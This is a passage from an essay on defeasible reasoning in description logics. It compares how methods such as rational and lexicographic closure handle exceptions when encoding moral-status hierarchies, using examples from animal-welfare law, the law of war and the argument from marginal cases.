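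This is drowning. A subclass that is exceptional in one respect loses every default of the wider class, including those that nobody disputes. In terms of ranks, "members of $C$ are normally $D$" follows only if a $C$ that is $D$ can have a lower rank than a $C$ that isn't. For research-bred rats the two ranks are equal:

$$\text{rank}(\text{ResearchRat} \sqcap \text{Protected}) = \text{rank}(\text{ResearchRat} \sqcap \neg\text{Protected}) = 1$$

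A protected research-bred rat is no more normal than an unprotected one, so the program cannot infer whether Pip is protected. Staff may misread a blank on the screen as meaning that Pip is unprotected.

Making statement 5 strict again doesn't help, because research-bred rats still fail the first round. Voluntary inspection doesn't help either. Rats in a laboratory that volunteers for inspection should be protected like any ordinary mammal, but their class has rank 2, so they also lose the default about cruelty.

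Casini and Straccia give an example in which an exception to one parent class also blocks inheritance from another. Pets normally play with children, and fish normally have gills. A red fish is both a pet and a fish, but it doesn't play with children. This makes it an exceptional pet, and rational closure no longer supports the conclusion that it has gills.

This happens because each individual has a single height, which has to measure how normal it is in every respect at once. *On the Logical Properties of the Description Logic DLN* (Bonatti and Sauro, 2018) criticises this assumption in logics of typicality. Under this assumption, if John is a more typical parent than Mary, he must also be a more typical driver and a more typical taxpayer. Likewise, Pip's exemption from inspection makes her a less normal mammal altogether.

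A designer can work around drowning by hand. One way is to make the protection from cruelty strict, since the algorithm never discards strict links, but then no subclass can be an exception to it. Another is to repeat the default for the subclass, as in "research-bred rats are normally protected from cruelty", which has rank 1 and therefore survives. With ten protections, each new exceptional class may need up to nine repeated defaults. Until someone adds them, changing one protection also removes the others without warning.

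### The rabbit on a meat farm

Drowning also affects beings that are not exceptions to any wider rule but belong to two conflicting classes. Take Bramble, a rabbit on a meat farm, and these four statements:

1. Rabbits are mammals.
2. Rabbits are normally inspected.
3. Food animals are normally not inspected.
4. Mammals are normally protected from cruelty.

Rabbits, food animals and mammals all pass the first round, so all three defaults have rank 0. Rabbits that are also food animals fail it, because they would have to be both inspected and not inspected. No defaults are left in the second round, so these rabbits have rank 1 and no defaults apply to them.

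The program reasonably reaches no conclusion about inspection, since a skeptical reasoner wouldn't reach one either. But it also reaches no conclusion about cruelty, although none of the statements gives a reason to doubt that protection. In Giordano and Gliozzi's example, which has the same structure, students are normally young and normally don't pay taxes, while employees normally pay them. Under rational closure, the conflict over taxes prevents the conclusion that employed students are normally young.

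This may be the more serious form of the problem for a hierarchy of moral status. The beings whose status people argue about are those that belong to several classes at once, such as the embryo with human and animal DNA. They would lose all their default protections because of a disagreement about one.

### Keeping as many defaults as possible

Lehmann's own remedy, lexicographic closure, keeps as many defaults as can be true together and gives priority to those of higher rank. For Pip, it first keeps "research-bred rats are normally not inspected". That rules out the default about inspecting mammals, but the default about cruelty is consistent with it, so she is not inspected but is protected from cruelty.

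The program considers two sets of defaults for Bramble. One contains the rule about inspecting rabbits, the other contains the rule about not inspecting food animals, and both contain the rule about cruelty. The sets tie because each has two defaults, so the program accepts only what follows from both. Bramble is therefore protected from cruelty, but the question of inspection stays open.

The weakness of this method is that it counts defaults, so people who disagree about a being's status could win by writing the same rule several times. Suppose somebody merges these statements with the rat example, which includes "mammals are normally inspected". Two defaults now favour inspecting Bramble and only one opposes it, so under lexicographic closure, she is inspected. Yet the extra default adds no new consideration about rabbits, which already had a rule to the same effect. An opponent could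 reverse the result by adding two more rules against inspecting food animals.

Giordano and Gliozzi (2019) object to this feature in *A reconstruction of multipreference closure* and propose a more cautious version. Their multipreference closure also gives priority to higher-ranked defaults, but it doesn't count how many are kept. Within a rank, one set beats another only if it keeps all the defaults the other keeps and at least one more. Neither of Bramble's two sets does that, before or after the merger, so the program draws no conclusion about inspection in either case, and she stays protected from cruelty. Pip's results are the same as under lexicographic closure.

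The more cautious method gives up rational monotony, the principle that if $C$s are normally $E$, then $C$s that are also $D$ are normally $E$ too, unless $C$s are normally not $D$. I think losing this principle matters less in a moral hierarchy than having conclusions depend on how many times somebody has written a rule.

Both methods may have to compare a very large number of sets. Giordano and Gliozzi's earlier paper avoids this with skeptical closure, which builds a single set, starting from the highest rank. At each rank it adds all the defaults that individually fit, unless they conflict as a group, in which case it stops. Pip keeps her protection because the default about inspecting mammals doesn't fit her even on its own, so it never enters the group. But all three of Bramble's defaults fit individually and conflict as a group, so the method stops and she loses her protection from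 cruelty again.

### Ranking only what is relevant

Casini and Straccia's inheritance-based logic goes back to using a network. To decide whether members of one class normally belong to another, the program collects only the links on routes between the two classes and ranks those links.

The only default on a route from *ResearchRat* to *ProtectedFromCruelty* is the one about protecting mammals. Nothing contradicts it, so research-bred rats are not exceptional for this question and inherit the protection. Between *ResearchRat* and *Inspected*, the program finds both of the conflicting defaults, so research-bred rats are exceptional and only their own default applies. Pip can therefore be an exceptional mammal with regard to inspection and still inherit the protection from cruelty.

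The program then adds its findings to the ontology as new defaults, including "research-bred rats are normally protected from cruelty", and runs rational closure on the enlarged ontology. This saves a designer from writing the repeated defaults by hand. The result still satisfies the same principles as rational closure.

Bramble's result depends on her classification. The network includes only classes that appear in the ontology's statements. If the ontology has a class *MeatRabbit*, placed under both *Rabbit* and *FoodAnimal*, the program finds an unopposed route from it to protection from cruelty and adds the default. If Bramble's record just lists her as a rabbit and a food animal, the program has no combined class to start from, and the final run of rational closure discards all her defaults, as before. A designer using this method should therefore create a class for every overlap that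 has members.

The method also propagates ambiguity, so it reaches no conclusion about whether staff may discard the nerve-cell culture.

### Showing conflicts to the person who wrote the rules

All the methods so far either settle Bramble's conflict or leave it open without reporting it. Bonatti and colleagues argue that an unresolved conflict often means the ontology's author forgot something, and that a program that hides the conflict makes the omission harder to find. Their logic of overriding, $\mathcal{DL}^N$, is meant to expose such conflicts.

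For each class $C$, the logic adds a class $\text{N}C$ of normal $C$s. The program goes through the defaults in order of priority. It applies each one to $\text{N}C$ unless that default and those of strictly higher priority would together leave $\text{N}C$ empty. In that case the default is overridden for $C$.

When more specific rules take priority, the program first applies "research-bred rats are normally not inspected" to the normal research-bred rats. It then overrides the lower-priority rule about inspecting mammals, because adding that rule would leave the class with no members. The rule about cruelty causes no conflict, so normal research-bred rats are not inspected but are protected from cruelty. These conclusions apply to Pip only if somebody also records that she is a *normal* research-bred rat.

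Neither inspection rule for *MeatRabbit* has priority, so neither can override the other. The program applies both, which leaves the class of normal meat rabbits empty. A standard check for empty classes will find this, and the author can then decide whether these rabbits should be inspected and add a default for them. Bonatti and colleagues illustrate this with whales and dolphins. Mammals normally have no fins, and sea animals normally do. An explicit statement in the ontology that dolphins have fins resolves the conflict for them, and normal dolphins still inherit lungs. The ontology's author forgot to add such a statement for whales, so the check shows that there are no normal whales.

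Until the author fixes the conflict, the program's other answers about normal meat rabbits are useless, as were the strict hierarchy's answers about the empty class of research-bred rats. The laboratory should run the check before anyone relies on the answers.

The priorities don't have to follow specificity. Bonatti and Sauro suggest that newer rules could override older ones, as is customary in law. This would suit a hierarchy that encodes legislation, where an amendment should replace the provision it contradicts even if neither is more specific.

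Bonatti and colleagues also argue that defaults can serve as a precaution, even when they don't describe what is typical. A drug database might assume by default that a drug has a certain contraindication, because a needless warning does less harm than a missing one. If somebody forgets to enter a new drug's contraindications, the warning still appears. A hierarchy of moral status could likewise protect a newly discovered species by default.

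### What each method costs

The results for the two animals are:

| Method | Pip | Bramble |
|---|---|---|
| Rational closure | Not inspected; no conclusion on cruelty | No conclusion on either |
| Skeptical closure | Not inspected; protected | No conclusion on either |
| Lexicographic closure | Not inspected; protected | Protected; inspection depends on how many rules favour each side |
| Multipreference closure | Not inspected; protected | Protected; no conclusion on inspection |
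| Inheritance-based logic | Not inspected; protected | Protected if the ontology has a class for meat rabbits; no conclusion on inspection |
| Logic of overriding | Not inspected; protected, if recorded as normal | The check reports a conflict |

Computer scientists usually measure how hard a problem is by how its worst-case running time grows with the size of the input. In $\mathcal{ALC}$, a description logic with "and", "or", "not" and relations, reasoning without defaults is already ExpTime-complete, so the time can grow exponentially with the size of the ontology. *Theoretical Foundations of Defeasible Description Logics* shows that rational closure belongs to the same class. Casini and Straccia prove the same for their inheritance-based logic, so preventing drowning in this way doesn't make reasoning harder by this measure.

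Lexicographic closure takes more computation than rational closure. In propositional logic, answering a question under rational closure is about as hard as checking that a formula has no counterexample (coNP-complete). Under lexicographic closure it is $\mathsf{P}^{\mathsf{NP}}$-complete, according to *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* (2026), so a program may have to solve a series of such problems. Giordano and Gliozzi note that there may be exponentially many sets of defaults to compare. Their skeptical closure needs at most about two checks per statement once the ranks are known.

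The differences matter most in the simpler description logics, which designers choose because reasoning in them takes only polynomial time. Casini, Straccia and Meyer report that the inheritance-based approach stays polynomial in $\mathcal{EL}$, the logic of their blood-cell example. In 2018 they knew of no polynomial method for lexicographic closure in that logic. The logic of overriding is also polynomial whenever the underlying logic is.

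### Large ontologies and large databases

Bonatti and colleagues have tested their logic on ontologies with more than 100,000 axioms. On versions of the Gene Ontology with defaults added, queries took 0.25 to 2.46 seconds. A hierarchy of moral status would probably be much smaller, so the number of classes should not be an obstacle. However, the tests used artificial defaults, and Bonatti and colleagues say that methods for benchmarking such reasoners are still at an early stage.

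A laboratory with ten thousand mammals has few rules but many records, so the relevant measure is data complexity, which is how the computation needed grows with the number of records when the rules stay the same. Haldimann, Ortiz and Šimkus (2025), in *Towards Practicable Defeasible Reasoning for ABoxes*, say that to their knowledge nobody had previously analysed the data complexity of defaults in description logics.

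Records are difficult to handle because the individuals in them are related to one another. Casini and Straccia describe a penguin and another bird that prey on the same animal. Birds normally eat only insects, penguins normally eat only fish, and no insect is a fish. If the program first treats the penguin as normal, the prey must be a fish, and the other bird becomes exceptional. If it starts with the other bird, the penguin becomes exceptional. The program's conclusions therefore depend on the order in which it considers the two birds, unless it accepts only conclusions that hold in every order.

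Haldimann and colleagues studied a rich description logic in which defaults apply only to individuals named in the records. They found that its data complexity is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, where the hardest problems are believed to be harder than NP-complete ones. Data complexity falls to polynomial time for a restricted type of ontology, in which a default can depend on an individual's neighbours only through facts listed in the records. Drowning remains a problem in both versions.

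A result from June 2026 is more encouraging. Casini and Straccia (2026) add defaults to DL-Lite in *Tractable Reasoning and Conjunctive Query Answering for Defeasible DL-Lite under Rational Closure*. DL-Lite is a family of simple logics designed for querying large databases, and it is the basis of one of OWL's official profiles. They prove that with defaults, the data complexity of answering queries stays in $\mathsf{AC}^0$, a very low class that also includes ordinary SQL queries.

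The method computes the rank of every class and individual in advance and stores the individuals' ranks in a database table. The number of checks needed to rank the classes grows at most with the cube of the number of defaults. The program then rewrites each question as a set of ordinary database queries. If the laboratory asks which animals are protected from cruelty, the program looks up the animals directly recorded as protected, along with the mammals and rats of rank 0. A database can do this quickly even for ten million animals.

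Pip has rank 1, so none of these queries returns her. The method is fast, but because it computes rational closure, it has the drowning problem, and the list of protected animals would leave out every research-bred rat. Until somebody proves a similar result for one of the remedies, a designer who wants this speed has to add the missing defaults by hand, or run the inheritance-based step first and store the results.

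### Tools

Some software exists for these logics. Giordano, Gliozzi and two colleagues presented RAT-OWL, a tool for reasoning with rational closure, in 2017. NoHR instead combines an ontology with separate rules that allow exceptions. Bonatti and colleagues built an implementation for their speed tests. In 2017 they were still improving it and wrote that description logic technology did not yet support this kind of reasoning. Casini and Straccia leave the implementation of their 2026 method in database systems such as Ontop and Mastro to future work. These papers offer proofs, worked examples and benchmark tests but describe no deployment, so it is unclear whether anyone uses such a tool outside research.

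A designer may not need a special reasoner. Bonatti and Sauro point out that a program can translate an ontology in their logic into an ordinary one in polynomial time, and any mature OWL reasoner can then use the result. The laboratory would have to repeat the translation whenever it changed the rules, because a new default can override an old one.

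## Should the more specific class win when protection is at stake?

Most of the methods described so far let a rule about research-bred rats override a rule about mammals, which is how Pip loses her inspections. If somebody added the default "research-bred rats are normally not protected from cruelty", she would lose that protection too. Preferring the more specific rule works well for deciding whether a penguin flies, but a rule that removes a protection needs a better justification than its specificity.

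### Evidence and authority

On questions of fact, a narrower class usually provides better evidence. Once we know that Tweety is a penguin, facts about penguins are a better guide to whether she flies than facts about birds in general.

Preferring the most specific class can make a prediction less reliable. Doyle and Wellman (1991), in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, describe Ronald Loui's problem of predicting whether the New York Mets will win today's baseball game. There are statistics for home games, for games in which Dwight Gooden pitches and for games in which Keith Hernandez plays, and today all three conditions hold. The most specific class is the games that meet all three, but there may be so few of them that a wider class gives a better prediction.

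"Mammals are protected from cruelty" is a rule rather than a prediction, so the argument from evidence doesn't apply to it. A survey showing that most laboratories mistreat their rats would not be a reason to drop the rule. Even good evidence about a group doesn't always justify treating its members differently. Doyle and Wellman give the example of redlining, in which a bank refuses loans to everyone in a neighbourhood it considers a bad risk. Statistics may support the bank's assessment, but the law often forbids the practice.

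Poole preferred the more specific explanation in his method, but did not expect that preference to suit every subject. For learning from examples, for instance, the most general theory that fits them may be preferable.

Lawyers have a version of specificity for norms, *lex specialis*, under which a special rule prevails over a general one. The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), which sets out how to handle conflicts between treaties, gives several reasons for it. A special rule is more concrete, so it often takes better account of the circumstances. It may also produce a fairer result and better reflect what the parties intended. Whether these reasons apply depends on who wrote the special rule and what they were considering.

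Congress had the authority to exclude research-bred rats from the US Animal Welfare Act, and it made its intent clear by naming them. The exclusion is harder to justify by circumstances, because being bred for research doesn't change what a rat can feel, and the Act doesn't exclude a wild-caught rat in the next cage.

According to the International Law Commission, a special rule doesn't normally extinguish the general one, which still applies to whatever the special rule leaves out. An exemption from inspection would therefore leave Pip's other protections in place. Rational closure drops them all, so it is a poor model of how lawyers read an exception.

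### Who may add a subclass?

Suppose the laboratory lets any staff member add classes to its hierarchy. A researcher creates the class *TrialRat* below *ResearchRat*, puts Pip in it, and adds the default "trial rats are normally not protected from cruelty". The program now concludes that Pip is not protected from cruelty. Nobody has edited the rule about mammals, and the person responsible for that rule may never find out.

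Poole counted it as an advantage that people can add exceptions without changing the general rule. In a hierarchy of protections, this means that anyone allowed to add a subclass can remove protection from its members. Classes are also easy to narrow. If a colleague responds by protecting trial rats in cage 14, the researcher can exempt those over a year old.

*On Universal Theories of Defaults* (Doyle, 1988) compares default rules to people making a group decision. Letting specific rules override general ones is then roughly like giving some members of the group more political power than others. That may be harmless when the rules are about birds, but it matters when one person writes the specific rule and another being is harmed by it.

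International law has a partial safeguard against this. The International Law Commission lists several reasons for letting a general rule prevail over a special one, including that the special rule would defeat the general rule's purpose or harm third parties who benefit from it. The Commission had treaties between states in mind, but Pip's position is similar because other people wrote the rule for her benefit and she has no say in an exemption.

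A designer could therefore let staff add protections for a narrower class, but let only someone with the authority to repeal the general rule add an exception that removes protection. The software would need to store who issued each rule. This restriction would stop the researcher from exempting Pip by inventing a class, but staff could still add needless protections, which can harm other beings.

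### Three legal principles, three answers

Besides specificity, lawyers use *lex superior*, under which the rule from the higher authority prevails, and *lex posterior*, under which the later rule prevails. These principles can disagree. Suppose three rules apply to Pip, each fixing exactly how often inspectors visit:

| Class | Issued by | Year | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | National parliament | 1990 | Once a year |
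| Mammals | Regional assembly | 2020 | Every month |
| Research-bred rats | City council | 2005 | None |

Inspectors visit once a year if the rule from the highest authority prevails, every month if the latest rule prevails, and never if the most specific rule prevails.

Counting how many principles favor each rule doesn't settle the conflict. The national rule beats the regional one on authority and specificity, and the regional rule beats the city's on authority and date. But the city's rule beats the national one on date and specificity, so each rule loses to another by two principles to one.

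Brewka (1996), in *A Legal Reasoning Example*, works through a conflict between two US laws. A creditor possesses a ship and wants to know whether her security interest, a claim on the ship that secures a debt, is "perfected", which roughly means enforceable against other creditors. Possession can be enough under the Uniform Commercial Code, but the Ship Mortgage Act requires her to file a financing statement, which she hasn't done. The Code is newer, but the Act is federal law and so has higher authority.

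Brewka's program represents the two laws and the two principles as rules that can defeat one another. The laws block each other, and so do the principles, so the program derives nothing beyond its initial facts. It reaches an answer only when someone adds a rule ranking the principles. The International Law Commission declines to rank specificity against date and recommends deciding by context.

### Why no general recipe will settle it

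Doyle and Wellman asked whether any automatic policy could combine principles like these in a reasonable way. They treat each principle as a ranking of the possible answers, which may leave some pairs unranked. The policy has to merge these into one overall ranking, subject to five conditions:

- It gives a coherent overall ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- If some principle ranks one answer above another and none ranks them the other way round, the overall ranking puts that answer higher too.
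- The overall ranking of two answers depends only on how the principles rank those two.
- No single principle determines the overall ranking regardless of the others.
- If any principle compares two answers, the overall ranking compares them too, even if it only puts them level.

Doyle and Wellman proved that no policy satisfies all five when there are at least three possible answers. Their proof adapts the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. The circle in Pip's inspections is an instance of Condorcet's paradox, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that Arrow showed the paradox is not just a fault in majority voting. Restricting the input to default rules doesn't help, because they found six simple defaults that produce every possible strict ordering of three answers.

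Each familiar policy violates at least one condition. Majority voting can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which violates the first. A policy that ranks answers only when the principles agree violates the last. A fixed order of principles, such as authority first, then date, then specificity, violates the fourth because the ranking by authority always prevails unless it is a tie.

A designer who insists on the other four conditions can only use a fixed order. Doyle and Wellman compare it to a hierarchy of courts, in which the highest court to address a case decides it. They object that it is too rigid, because the lower principles can never outweigh the top one, even if they all oppose it, and anyone who discovers a new principle has to fit it into the existing order.

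Some rigidity is useful in a hierarchy of protections. If rules are ranked first by authority, specificity only decides between rules of equal authority, so the city council can't cancel Pip's inspections. But this ranking doesn't always favour the animal. A national rule exempting research-bred rats would defeat a city rule protecting them, unless parliament had framed its rule as a minimum that cities may exceed. The ranking also doesn't stop parliament from exempting the rats itself.

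The theorem does not apply to a question with only two answers, such as whether Pip is protected, and a majority of the three principles could settle it. This exception is of limited use because default reasoning compares whole descriptions of a situation, and two independent protections already give four combinations to compare.

Another option is to measure how strongly each consideration favours an answer. If the strengths are on a common scale, a program can add them with suitable weights and pick the answer with the highest total. Doyle and Wellman suspected that designers would not want to supply all these numbers. The law of war shows what supplying them requires and where a legal system relies on classes instead.

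### Layers of protection in war

The law of war protects people by class, with exceptions to the exceptions. The main rules come from the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977:

| Person | Lawful target? | Treaty article |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | No | Additional Protocol I, Article 51 |
| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | Yes, while doing so | Protocol I, Article 51(3); Protocol II, Article 13(3) |
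| Combatant | Yes | Protocol I, Articles 43 and 48 |
| Fighter who has surrendered or is incapacitated by wounds | No | Protocol I, Article 41 |
| Medic or chaplain in the armed forces | No | First Geneva Convention, Article 24 |

The more specific class gives the right answer in every row. A civilian who joins an attack becomes a lawful target, and if wounds then put her out of action, she is protected again. Under Article 41, a wounded fighter who resumes shooting loses that protection.

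A designer should not add a strict link from *member of the armed forces* to *combatant* because, as the international lawyer Dinstein points out, medics and chaplains belong to the armed forces but are not combatants. A default link would be safe, since a narrower rule about medics could override it.

The objections to specificity have less force here. States agreed to the exceptions in the treaties, so a commander cannot exempt the civilians of one village by inventing a class for them. The exceptions also depend roughly on whether the person is fighting, which is relevant to the protection.

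Protection also depends on what a person is doing at the time. Article 51(3), reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2006) describes direct participation as individual conduct that suspends protection for as long as it lasts. A program therefore needs to record when a person enters and leaves the class of direct participants. If somebody records a farmer as a participant and never removes the entry, the program will keep treating him as a target after he returns to his fields.

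Lawyers describe the exception in ways that a programmer would encode differently. In the ICRC's account, participants are civilians whose protection is suspended, which is an exception to a default. In Dinstein's, they lose their civilian status while they participate, which moves them to another class. If the program attaches other protections to *civilian*, moving them removes those as well, just as moving research-bred rats out of *mammal* removed their protection from cruelty.

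The definition of direct participation also raises the problem of who may add a subclass. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines it as an individual's specific involvement in acts of hostility, as distinct from the general conduct of war. But the ICRC notes that neither the Conventions nor the Protocols define which conduct counts, and it has issued guidance to fill that gap. A programmer who counted selling food to fighters as direct participation would expose many civilians to attack without changing the rule that protects them.

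Article 50 of Protocol I partly guards against bad data. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* explains that a person whose status is in doubt must be considered a civilian. A person with a blank record is therefore protected, whereas Clover the rabbit's blank record left her unprotected under the rewritten strict rule for inspections.

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) formalises part of this law in a hypothetical targeting system based on NATO's procedure for choosing targets. The system applies the rule on distinguishing civilians from combatants when it identifies targets. When it compares weapons and methods, it scores the expected military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. It rejects any attack whose ratio of harm to advantage exceeds a fixed limit, then selects the remaining option with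 the best feasible ratio of advantage to harm.

This approach uses numbers to settle conflicts, as Doyle and Wellman suggested, but the numbers are hard to justify. Zurek and colleagues observe that every commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but that it is unclear whether a farmer's death is less grave than a health worker's. Reasonable commanders can also disagree about whether an attack is proportionate. Assigning people and objects to classes can be difficult too. Zurek and colleagues expect software to distinguish military aircraft from civilian ones in the near future, but they list direct participation in hostilities, a classification on which a civilian's life may depend, among the things still difficult to identify.

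### Can a class survive if everything can be cancelled?

Ronald Brachman argued in 1985 that if every property of a class can be cancelled, the class has no definition. For example, a triangle has three sides by definition. If that were only a default, someone could enter a triangle with four sides, and the program would have no grounds for rejecting it.

The same could happen with *sentient being*. If the link from this class to *can have experiences* is a default, a developer could list research-bred rats as sentient beings that normally have no experiences, and the program would accept the entry. The program also couldn't infer that an animal is sentient from the fact that it has experiences, because having experiences would no longer be part of what "sentient" means. Someone would have to decide to list each member of the class.

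Horty and Thomason (1988), in *Mixing Strict and Defeasible Inheritance*, accept that a system with only defaults cannot represent definitions. Their answer is a network containing both strict links and defaults. With $\Rightarrow$ for a strict link, a mixed version of the rat example could be:

$$\text{ResearchRat} \Rightarrow \text{Rat} \Rightarrow \text{Mammal} \Rightarrow \text{ProtectedFromCruelty}$$
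$$\text{Mammal} \rightarrow \text{Inspected} \qquad \text{ResearchRat} \nrightarrow \text{Inspected}$$

Pip still loses her inspections, but her protection from cruelty now follows from strict links alone. No default can defeat it, so the researcher's rule about trial rats has no effect. If the researcher makes that rule strict, *TrialRat* becomes an empty class, and a routine check will detect the problem before anyone relies on the hierarchy.

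Making the protection strict doesn't stop someone from changing who belongs to the class. Congress didn't need to add an exception to exclude Pip, because it could change the Act's definition of "animal". A strict protection is safer when it is attached to a biological class such as *mammal* than to a legal class that the people it restrains can redefine.

### Protections that no subclass can cancel

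Human rights law provides a model for deciding which protections to make strict. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend some rights in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but not others, including the right to life and the prohibitions of torture and slavery. International law also has a small group of norms, called *jus cogens*, that no special rule can set aside, according to the International Law Commission.

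These rights suggest that a protection should be strict if no emergency or membership of a narrower class could justify removing it. Protection from torture meets this test, and protection from cruelty is a plausible equivalent for Pip. Inspection doesn't meet it, because a government could replace inspection with a better way of preventing mistreatment.

A right that nobody may suspend can still leave room for special rules. The Covenant forbids *arbitrary* killing. In a 1996 opinion that the International Law Commission quotes, the International Court of Justice held that this right continues in wartime, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. A soldier can therefore lawfully kill an enemy combatant without any exception to the right. The ban on torture has no word like "arbitrary" for special rules to define.

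"Cruelty" could work like "arbitrary". If someone defines it as pain that serves no research purpose, staff can do painful experiments on Pip without changing the strict rule. The definition therefore needs as much protection from editing as the rule.

Strict protections can also collide. Suppose the hierarchy contains two of them, "nobody may kill a mammal" and "nobody may leave a mammal in severe pain". Pip develops an incurable tumour, and painkillers no longer work. Staff can only kill her ($K$) or leave her in pain ($P$), and the rules exclude both:

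$$K \vee P,\quad \neg K,\quad \neg P \;\vdash\; \bot$$

Specificity can't resolve this contradiction, because both rules are about mammals and neither is a default. The designer has to weaken one of them. The rule against killing could become a default, with an exception for suffering that can't be relieved any other way. A designer who thinks killing is always worse would weaken the rule about pain instead.

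Strict protections are less likely to conflict if they only require people to refrain from something. A government can refrain from torturing any number of people at once. By contrast, "every wounded person must receive treatment immediately" creates conflicting duties as soon as there are two casualties and one medic, so it is better as a default. Some rules worded as prohibitions, such as "nobody may leave a mammal in severe pain", also require staff to act.

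Limiting each protection to its own subject doesn't rule out collisions either. Doyle and Wellman cite a result by the economist Amartya Sen that applies to four outcomes, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Suppose one protection has the final say between $a$ and $b$, and ranks $a$ higher. Another has the final say between $c$ and $d$, and ranks $c$ higher. If every consideration favours $b$ over $c$ and $d$ over $a$, the ranking goes round in a circle:

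$$a \succ b \succ c \succ d \succ a$$

Here $\succ$ means "ranks above". Whichever outcome the program chooses, another ranks above it. A designer who wants several strict protections therefore has to check them together, by looking for situations where every available option breaks at least one of them.

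## Does an individual share its kind's status if it lacks the kind's typical feature?

A strict protection for all humans covers newborns as fully as adults. But if humans deserve it because they can reason, it is hard to see why it should cover a newborn, who can't, or someone whose brain injury means they never will. If it should cover them anyway, reasoning can't be the whole explanation, and whatever else justifies the protection may also apply to some animals.

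Ada and Ben are imaginary people. Ada is an adult who can reason. Ben had a severe brain injury at birth and will never be able to reason. Most people would give them both full moral status, the highest there is, but philosophers disagree about why Ben has it.

### The argument from marginal cases

Tommy is a real chimpanzee whose owners kept him alone in a cage in New York State. Animal advocates compare chimpanzees like him with humans like Ben in what philosophers call the argument from marginal cases. One version goes:

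1. Tommy's mental capacities are at least as great as Ben's.
2. Ben has full moral status.
3. If one being's mental capacities are at least as great as another's, its moral status is at least as high.
4. So Tommy has full moral status.

With $c$ for a being's capacities and $s$ for its status, the third premise is:

$$c(x) \geq c(y) \rightarrow s(x) \geq s(y)$$

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, but logic doesn't determine which one. Someone who is certain that Tommy lacks full status, and who accepts premises 1 and 3, must conclude that Ben lacks it too.

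The law professor Richard Cupp opposes the argument, and finds its name unsettling because few people want to think of any human as marginal. In *Cognitively Impaired Humans, Intelligent Animals, and Legal Personhood*, Cupp (2017) doubts that a single scale can measure both humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees can remember where nine numbers appeared on a screen, which very few humans can do, while humans with impairments may have abilities that chimpanzees lack. Cupp notes that under 2% of people with intellectual disabilities have a profound form. But one suitable human is enough for the argument, and Cupp accepts that a child born in a persistent vegetative state presumably has no cognitive ability. The dispute is therefore mostly about premise 3.

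### The reply from kinds

The philosopher Carl Cohen rejects premise 3. In *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research* (1986), he argues that rights are claims within a community of moral agents, so only beings of a kind capable of moral judgment have rights. Critics object that this excludes people who are brain-damaged, comatose or senile. Cohen answers that "The issue is one of kind", and that the capacity for moral judgment is not a test that humans must pass individually. He holds that humans are a kind of being that may be experimented on only with their voluntary consent. Taken literally, this rule forbids all experiments on Ben, because he can never consent.

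Cohen's view still leaves animals with some moral status. People ought to treat them humanely, he says, even though animals have no rights.

The reply fits how people think about disability. Ben's inability to reason is a misfortune, and doctors would treat it if they could. Nobody thinks Tommy is disabled because he can't follow a legal argument. To explain the difference, we have to mention what is normal for each kind.

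Cohen also writes that disabled humans retain what animals have never had. This claim fits a judge with dementia better than it fits Ben, who has never been able to reason. Ben can have retained only his membership of the human kind, so Cohen needs a reason why membership matters by itself.

Other philosophers offer such reasons. T. M. Scanlon holds that the beings we can wrong include at least all those of a kind normally capable of responding to reasons, and that being born to humans is itself a strong reason to give someone the same status as other humans. John Finnis, a natural law theorist, holds that every human has a root capacity for reason from the beginning of life, even if it never develops. Eva Kittay, who writes about disability, bases moral personhood mainly on relationships of care instead of a list of mental abilities. On her approach, Ben's place in a family supports his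 moral personhood directly, rather than making up for his lack of an ability that Ada has.

### Moral individualism

James Rachels named the opposing view moral individualism. On this view, how we should treat a being depends on its own characteristics, not on what is normal for its group. Rachels imagined a chimpanzee who learns to read, discusses science and asks to attend university classes. It would be absurd to refuse the request because normal chimpanzees can't read. If the norm for chimpanzees shouldn't count against this one, it is unclear why the norm for humans should count in Ben's favour.

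A defender of kinds can answer that a norm may raise a being's status but never lower it. This is consistent, but it needs a justification. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, defends individualism against several proposed justifications, including the "nature-of-the-kind argument" and the idea that all humans share a form of life in which no animal can fully participate. He concludes that none succeeds.

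Individualism has its own problem. If status depends on a demanding feature such as reasoning, Ben has less status than Ada, which most people find repugnant. If it depends on a less demanding feature, such as the ability to feel, Ben may qualify fully, but then so does Pip, the research-bred rat. An individualist who wants to rank Ben equal to Ada and above Pip has to find something about Ben himself that justifies the ranking.

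Another objection to basing moral status on kind comes from biology. *Chimpanzee Rights*, a book by Andrews, Comstock and eleven other philosophers who support Tommy's case, argues that no morally relevant property belongs to all humans and only to humans. Language, rationality and morality vary among humans, and everyone spends part of life without them. Being human therefore predicts these capacities but doesn't guarantee them.

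A human who cannot reason is a counterexample to the claim that every human can, which follows in SUMO if its link from humans to cognitive agents is strict. But Cohen needs only the default that humans *normally* can reason, which allows for variation.

Andrews and colleagues also ask a harder question, which is why species should matter more than genus. Ben belongs to many classes with different norms. Humans normally reason, mammals normally don't, and humans with Ben's injury normally don't either. A rule that favors the most specific class would use the last of these, which wouldn't give Cohen the answer he wants. A defender of kinds therefore needs a reason from outside the hierarchy for using *human*.

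### Inheriting a feature and inheriting a status

The two views correspond to two different networks. In the first, humans get their status from a feature:

$$\text{Human} \rightarrow \text{CanReason} \rightarrow \text{FullStatus}$$

In the second, they get it directly, and the link to reasoning is a separate fact about them. As before, $\Rightarrow$ is a strict link:

$$\text{Human} \rightarrow \text{CanReason} \qquad\quad \text{Human} \Rightarrow \text{FullStatus}$$

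If the program's only data about Ada and Ben is that they are humans, both networks imply that they can reason and have full status. Once somebody records that Ben can't reason, neither network implies that he can, just as a program drops the conclusion that Tweety flies when somebody adds that she is a penguin. The first network also no longer implies that Ben has full status, because his only path to it went through reasoning. The second still does, because his status there never depended on that path.

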